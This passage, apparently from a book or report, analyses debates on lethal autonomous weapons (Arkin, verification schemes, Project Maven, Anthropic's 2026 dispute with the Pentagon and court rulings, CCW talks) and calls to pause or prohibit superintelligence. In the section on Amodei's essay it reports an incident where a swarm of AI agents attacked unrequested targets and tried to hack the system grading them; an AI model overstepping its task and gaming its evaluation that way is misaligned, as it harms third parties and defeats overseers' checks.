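Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed that someone is a combatant, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He also designed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke its programmed rules.

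Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against these weapons, replies that no machine can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian when neither wears a uniform, or judge whether a military gain justifies the expected civilian deaths. Better technology could weaken this reply. Two others would survive it:

- Software that can recognise an unlawful attack could veto a human's order to fire. An army would then get the benefit Arkin describes without letting a machine start an attack.
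- A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 4 of every 100 attacks and machines do so in 2. If machines are so cheap and safe for their owner that the army attacks three times as often, the number of wrongful attacks rises from 4 to 6.

Arkin also partly agrees with his opponents. He has supported a moratorium until machines meet the standard he describes, but not a permanent ban. They still disagree about whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

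The second objection is that nobody can verify a ban on software that an army could install after the inspectors leave. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed checking the attacks instead of the weapons. For every attack, an army would store a record of what the operator saw and who gave the order. It would regularly hand over a cryptographic hash of its records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the records. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code.

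This would make it hard to alter records later, but an army could still fake one at the time of the attack. And if a drone has lost its radio link, there is no operator's screen to record. The scheme would therefore work best for the attacks that cause the least concern. Supporters of a ban can point out that the protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections either and has held so far, although armies had much less use for those lasers.

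The third objection is that an army must match its enemy, because soldiers who wait for human approval may lose to weapons that react in milliseconds. Shortly after the 2015 letter appeared, the technology journalist Evan Ackerman argued that no treaty could stop people from building such weapons, because the parts are easy to get. Russell, Walsh and the physicist Max Tegmark answered that a ban could prevent arms companies from producing them in huge numbers, even if it could not stop every small workshop from building them.

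An army can often answer a weapon without copying it. The best defence against a swarm of drones is a weapon that shoots down drones, which a ban on weapons that select people as targets would allow. But this does not help an outnumbered country that wants autonomous weapons to stop invading infantry. The need to match an enemy is the hardest of the three objections to answer, because it gets stronger as an attack becomes more likely.

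### From asking governments to making promises

In August 2017, founders and executives of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, including China and Russia, signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, were among them. The signatories said they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons. They also regretted that the first meeting of the UN's new expert group, due to start the day the letter was released, had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions.

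The letter's signers asked governments to prevent an arms race and find a way "to protect us all from these dangers". They offered technical advice and made no promises about their own products. Newspapers widely reported the letter as a call for a ban, though it does not use that word.

In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute released a pledge whose signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, along with well over a hundred others and thousands of individuals.

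| | Who signed | What they asked governments for | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | Researchers and the public | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Nothing |
| 2017 letter | Company founders and executives | A way to prevent an arms race | Technical advice |
| 2018 pledge | Companies, other organisations and individuals | Strong norms and laws against lethal autonomous weapons | Not to build, trade, use or support them |

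The pledge had no inspectors and no penalties, and most of its signers had never planned to build a weapon. It also did not define what counts as support. A company that sells image recognition or a language model may not know that a customer has put it in a drone. Most of the later disputes were about such general-purpose technology.

### KAIST and Project Maven

Researchers first tried a boycott in South Korea. In February 2018, KAIST, a leading technical university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. A newspaper reported that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. In April, Walsh and more than 50 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it until its president promised not to develop weapons without meaningful human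 control.

The president, Shin Sung-chul, gave that assurance almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. It was a good test of exclusion because a university depends on visitors, co-authors and reputation, while each professor who joined the boycott gave up very little. The boycott produced a public promise, but it may not have changed any research, since Shin said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons and the centre stayed open with the same partner.

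Google faced pressure from its own employees over Project Maven, a Pentagon program started in 2017 that used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. After learning in early 2018 that Google was helping, several thousand employees signed a letter arguing that the company should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

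Maven was not a lethal autonomous weapon, because it did not choose targets or fire at them. The employees objected more broadly to helping an army find people to kill. In its new AI principles that month, Google made an equally broad promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies mainly intended to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

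The Pentagon lost little, since it continued Maven with other contractors, including the data analysis company Palantir. Google also gave up little, because one early contract mattered less to it than keeping skilled engineers. That changed as military AI became a larger market and employees became easier to replace. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 workers over protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

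On 4 February 2025, Google removed the promise on weapons and surveillance from its principles, six years and eight months after making it. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter and now ran Google DeepMind, announced the change with James Manyika, another Google executive. They cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development. The 2015 letter was meant to forestall this argument that each side must build because others will.

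Google needed no outsider's agreement to drop the promise and faced no penalty beyond criticism, which shows how weak a company's promise is when made only to itself. The change did not commit Google to making autonomous weapons, and the narrower pledge that DeepMind signed in 2018 still stands.

### What Anthropic refused

The most costly refusal so far came from Anthropic, which wanted to work with the military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

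Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

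In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive explained what the company would and would not accept. Together with the court's account, it gives this picture:

| Use or request | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis, operational planning and offensive cyber operations | Allowed |
| Foreign intelligence | Allowed if lawful |
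| Partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine | Accepted as vital to defending democracies |
| Research to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable | Offered to help |
| Fully autonomous weapons that run on today's models | Refused |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Refused |
| Switching the Pentagon to another supplier | Offered to help |

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were not reliable enough and proper oversight did not yet exist. He did not argue that machines must never decide to kill, so his position is a conditional moratorium, close to Arkin's view and well short of the 2018 pledge. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a full picture of anyone's life from records the government is already allowed to buy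 without a warrant.

### The deadline and the penalty

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. He refused on 26 February. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit.

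The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Amodei had noted that the government had never applied this label to an American company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

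Here the government penalized caution, unlike in the earlier example of two competing teams, where a penalty for hurrying made caution worthwhile. Anthropic could bear the penalty because most of its customers are not militaries. A drone maker that sells only to the Pentagon would probably have gone bankrupt or given in.

### The other companies and their staff

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees tried to prevent their own companies from taking Anthropic's place. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. They argued that the Pentagon was pressuring each company with the fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood. Their reasoning closely fits an assurance game, in which a public show of support can change the outcome without changing what anyone wants.

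It did not work. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the contract protected against the same two uses. The wording it published allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also argued that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

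OpenAI's promise about weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. The current directive does not require a person to approve each target, and if the department relaxed its policy further, the contract might allow more. The cloud restriction hinders use in a small drone under jamming, but much less in a weapon with a reliable connection. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and apologised for the memo in a statement from Anthropic after it leaked.

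Employees continued to object after the deal. In March, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work because the company could not see how the Pentagon used its models on a secret network. A similar protest had ended a contract in 2018, but this time Google reportedly agreed, at about the same time as the request, to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

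### The government's case

The Pentagon denied that it wanted to use Claude for either purpose. Common Dreams quoted its spokesman, Sean Parnell, calling that story fake and describing the demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes as "a simple, commonsense request". On this account, the dispute was about who decides how Claude is used. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said publicly in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

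Officials also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, as Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in the four-page memo behind the designation. He gave four reasons for distrusting the company: it had insisted on limits stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in military operations, become "increasingly hostile" in the press during private negotiations, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael later explained that the approval role referred to a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. Press reports identified the operation in the fourth reason as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon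 that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He thought a company could criticise the government and turn down its business, but that an army faces too much uncertainty when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

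The argument about authority is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and few people would want arms makers to choose a country's wars. However, it justifies buying from another company, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, and gives little support to punishing Anthropic. The word "lawful" also restrains the Pentagon less than it seems to, because no treaty or American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons. A contract for any lawful use therefore largely leaves the decision on whether to use them to the department that wants them.

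There is less evidence for the fear of sabotage. Both sides accept that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

### Two courts, two answers

The government used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
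| Law | A 2010 provision on defence purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

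In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, for cybersecurity. The email and these discussions fit poorly with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

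The judges in Washington were applying a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority's best point is that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely for ever on models "trapped in amber". Control over the next model gives a supplier some power, even if it has none over the current one. But the same is true of every other AI company, including those that replaced Anthropic.

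Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In her opinion, the law covers deception and subversion but not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling will discourage other companies from setting limits.

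On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now the Washington designation remains in force, and Anthropic's two limits do not bind the Pentagon.

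### Treaty talks in 2026

A treaty would remove the problem that both Google and Anthropic faced, since every company would have to refuse the same work and none would lose business by doing so. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging them to start negotiating. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, but China did not.

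Ninety-two percent of the states that took part supported negotiations. But the General Assembly cannot give orders to the convention, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They have not agreed on a new protocol since 2003.

Before the convention's conference in Geneva in November, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding protocol, and a group of seven had asked for 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count of supporters halfway through the conference.

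The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and it raised so many procedural objections that the organisers had to cancel some formal meetings. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia is right that the law forbids attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine chooses the target, but the law does not clearly require a person to choose. Supporters of a treaty want to add that requirement.

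The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a compromise. An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross said publicly that it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. One diplomat who wanted a treaty called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". States that oppose a treaty can still block one in 2028.

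Some observers want willing states to negotiate outside the existing treaty talks. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, but many armies still destroyed their stocks because of them. The weakness of this route became clear in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put those countries under the same pressure.

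### Autonomy in current wars

The talks are also lagging behind the use of these weapons. The Reuters report carried by The News International named Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where the use of lethal autonomous weapons is causing alarm. Like the earlier reports from Libya and Ukraine, it does not show how often a machine has selected a person to attack without any human decision. Armies rarely publish such details, and survivors cannot determine them from the damage.

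Much of the AI in these wars helps people choose targets, but people make the final decision. The American military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran, and said that humans made the final decisions. Such systems are outside both the definition in the 2015 letter and Anthropic's limit on weapons.

Human review of a target can still be very brief. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the report is accurate, a rule that only requires a human to approve each attack would have allowed the practice. Governments now have until 2028 to define meaningful human control, and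 whether the practice would meet that standard depends on the definition.

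## Calls to prohibit or pause superintelligence

Governments have agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons, but the pressure to stop superintelligence has come mostly from open letters. Supporters of stopping it want three different things.

| Demand | When it ends | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A pause of fixed length | On a set date | Signers of the March 2023 letter |
| A prohibition until conditions are met | When someone judges that they are met | Signers of the October 2025 statement |
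| A permanent ban | Never | 30% of American adults in a 2025 poll |

Pauses and prohibitions are easily confused. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) described the 2025 statement as a call for a pause, while the statement's organisers called it a ban in their newsletter. The difference matters because a company can wait out a fixed pause without solving any safety problem, whereas a conditional prohibition requires somebody to decide whether the problem is solved.

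### Six months in 2023

The Future of Life Institute released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signers also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and hold companies liable for harm.

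Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, and The Decoder also found three DeepMind researchers on the list. The number of signatures eventually reached 31,810. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter spread on social media before its planned release, and people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed.

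Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. When asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute suggested a limit on the computation used in training but gave no number. It believed that the companies wanted a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. That would be true in an assurance game, but only if each company could check that the others had stopped.

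No general pause followed. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*. He also complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Google DeepMind was meanwhile developing its Gemini model, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) lists what else happened within six months:

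- Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, about four months after signing.
- Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic.
- OpenAI enabled its chatbot to process images and speech.
- Meta was reportedly preparing a model to match OpenAI's best.

OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's main demand for a while without changing its plans. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate about pausing AI whose organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would end without delaying it.

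Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. Voters were telling pollsters they were worried, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish rules. The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of GPT-4, which would have alarmed many people anyway. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a commercial interest in the matter, but a community norm does depend on the respect of the people it is meant to restrain.

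By September, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was calling for a halt with no fixed end date. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, he said more powerful models should be held back "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards".

### The statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the institute released a statement that calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its signers want the prohibition to stay in place until two conditions are met:

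- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

A note above the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". But the press release uses "most" tasks, which could include a system with serious weaknesses.

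The signatories are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* (Future of Life Institute) reports that AI researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed.

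More than 800 people had signed the statement at its launch, more than 15,000 by that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The statement's own site later listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another page on the institute's website listed 134,015. The two pages may date from different times.

The organisers wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. This could help in an assurance game, but most signers do not train frontier models. Their signatures put political pressure on OpenAI and Google, but neither company can learn from them whether the other would stop.

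### What the poll found

The institute also commissioned an online poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the polling firm weighted the results to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the headline figure of 64% into the two answers it combines.

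| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation.

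Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" goes further than these results. Only 5% wanted to develop it as quickly as possible, but the other 95% included people who would leave development to normal business processes and people with no clear view.

Support for a pause also looks soft. 64% of respondents favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, but they could support several approaches at once, and regulating AI like software was more popular overall. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the most popular option.

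Respondents read arguments on both sides before answering, which makes the poll fairer than many polls by campaign groups. They also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have worried some respondents. The institute has called for more surveys by independent researchers.

### Who would judge the two conditions

The statement does not name anyone to judge whether its conditions are met, and "broad" consensus could mean many things. If it meant 90% agreement, the threshold the Asilomar organisers used in 2017, just over a tenth of scientists could keep the prohibition in force. A bare majority would allow development to resume while nearly half of the experts still expected a disaster.

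It is also unclear which scientists would count. Company researchers know the most capable models best but have money at stake, and outsiders often lack access to them. Poll respondents most wanted international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI; technology companies came fourth.

The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely. Proof that it can be controlled would not be enough if they expected a company to rush and ignore the control method.

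Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a series of favourable polls. The institute polled only Americans, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone. Even in the United States, support could rise above 70% only if some of the people who now say "never" changed their minds.

Russell considers the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose developers think it could cause human extinction. He described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher who also signed, wrote in Asia Times that it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

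Russell's description fits the first condition well, since governments already keep medicines off the market until their makers have shown they are safe. But a drug company can make and test a drug before approval, whereas the statement calls for prohibiting development itself, so the evidence of safety would have to come from weaker systems or from theory. The second condition is separate from safety, since the public could reject a safe superintelligence because it would take their jobs.

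The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement lacked details on how to carry out a moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. His reply is reasonable, but it means the signatures show support for a goal and not for any particular plan.

### How a prohibition could work

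Scher and colleagues have written one of the more detailed plans. It would restrict research and set up an inspection system, in addition to the limits on training runs and unmonitored chips described earlier.

| What the plan restricts | How others would detect a violation |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | Inspectors with continuing physical access to chips check whether they are training new models or running existing ones |
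| Hidden chips | Purchase records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers |
| Research towards superintelligence | Interviews with researchers, intelligence and whistleblowers |
| New methods in medium-sized training runs | Inspectors compare the methods used with an approved list |

Assuming each Nvidia H100 chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its peak, the 16 chips that anyone could keep without monitoring would take roughly two weeks to reach 10²² operations, the level at which training needs approval. They would take about four years to reach 10²⁴, the absolute limit. A small group of chips hidden from inspectors could therefore easily break the approval rule but not the limit, though better methods could get more capability from the same computation.

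Scher and colleagues call restrictions on AI research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because capabilities grow through better algorithms as well as more chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research, which would make monitoring them feasible. Monitoring would still be very intrusive, and the researchers might disagree about which ideas count as progress towards superintelligence.

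The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that other powerful states could join. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a state or company caught working towards superintelligence, and could then use other means to disrupt the project. The paper does not define these means, but they presumably include sabotage and perhaps military force.

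The paper suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods work. Work could then resume in a single project under global monitoring. Governments would make the final decision, so the plan gives the public a weaker role than the 2025 statement does.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply applies only if somebody learns to control superintelligence, because otherwise those people would not be in charge.

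### What would anyone do with the time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have used it well. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or significantly deceive people, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

He thinks 2026 is different. Since about the summer, AI has advanced much faster because it increasingly helps build its next generation. He was also alarmed by an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Current models also give researchers plenty to study, and he believes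 an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He wants development to slow but not stop.

Amodei is probably right about alignment experiments, but the 2023 letter also called for other work. Governments did not need more capable models to set up regulators, track computing power or work out how to verify a pause. Amodei's argument also implies that the best time to pause is late, when models are advanced enough to learn from but not yet dangerous, and nobody can reliably predict when that time will end.

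Some researchers hope a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help, while stronger systems pose more of the danger the research is meant to remove. They think a five-year pause might still reduce the risk substantially.

### What builds up during a pause

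Another objection is that capabilities may jump when training resumes after a pause, because chip makers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier, the same chips could do the work of nine times as many after a two-year pause. If the number of chips also doubled in that time, the first new models could benefit from the equivalent of an 18-fold increase in computing power.

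Such a jump would deprive developers of the intermediate models from which they might have learned how to control the next ones, even if it did not bring superintelligence sooner than it would have come without a pause.

A ban on the relevant research would stop most of the build-up in methods, which is a good argument for a broad prohibition over a simple pause on training. But Scher and colleagues admit that a country could still break the agreement quickly because it would keep its chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues accept the greater danger of leaving the hardware in place to make the agreement easier to adopt.

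### Less careful countries

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute answered this objection by saying that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". That reply now looks weak, because Scher and colleagues later estimated a US lead so small that a six-month pause by the United States alone could erase it.

Supporters of a prohibition therefore want it to cover all countries, so the objection becomes whether governments would agree. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, 2026). Other leaders there called for pacing and coordination. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these calls in *Statement* (2026) but wanted practical solutions.

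Aguirre also points out that China requires companies to get approval before releasing chatbots, which shows that a government can slow AI down if it wants to. But a government can control what the public uses much more easily than it can give up a capability it believes will decide who leads the world.

### Delayed benefits

Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a halt lasting decades would lead to a great many preventable deaths.

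Supporters of the 2025 statement reply that specialised tools can provide much of the benefit without superintelligence. This is plausible for some diseases, though nobody knows how many. The benefit also depends on how quickly discoveries reach patients. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If trials stay slow, delaying superintelligence would postpone fewer cures than supporters of superintelligence expect. Kapoor and colleagues would rather speed up testing.

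### Is superintelligence the wrong focus?

Kapoor and colleagues also object to how campaigners frame the problem. They think many AI executives and some of their strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would transform society by itself. In their view, slow adaptation by people and organisations limits AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they want alignment to be only one of many defences. They consider society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm, the most neglected of these.

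They also doubt that AI will soon automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. Amodei, by contrast, reports that AI's help in building its successors is already the main cause of faster progress. Both claims can be true if AI speeds up the many routine parts of research but cannot do a whole project well. In that case, though, one failed project is weak evidence of how fast the field is moving.

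Scher and colleagues consider resilience worthwhile but insufficient. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper to attack with than to defend against, and even where defence would eventually win, attackers could act before it is ready. This is a strong argument against relying on resilience alone, but Kapoor and colleagues do not propose that. Their objection to prohibition does more to show what a ban would leave undone than to show that it would be wrong. Slow institutions also give little protection against a system that does not need their permission, such as a swarm of agents that breaks into computers.

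### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four American non-profit groups asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about extinction. In their complaint they write that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

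The request goes further than the 2025 statement because it covers new models well short of superintelligence. If the groups won, none of the five companies would have to fear that the others would carry on, but the order would not stop developers in China.

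## Slowing down on condition that rivals do the same

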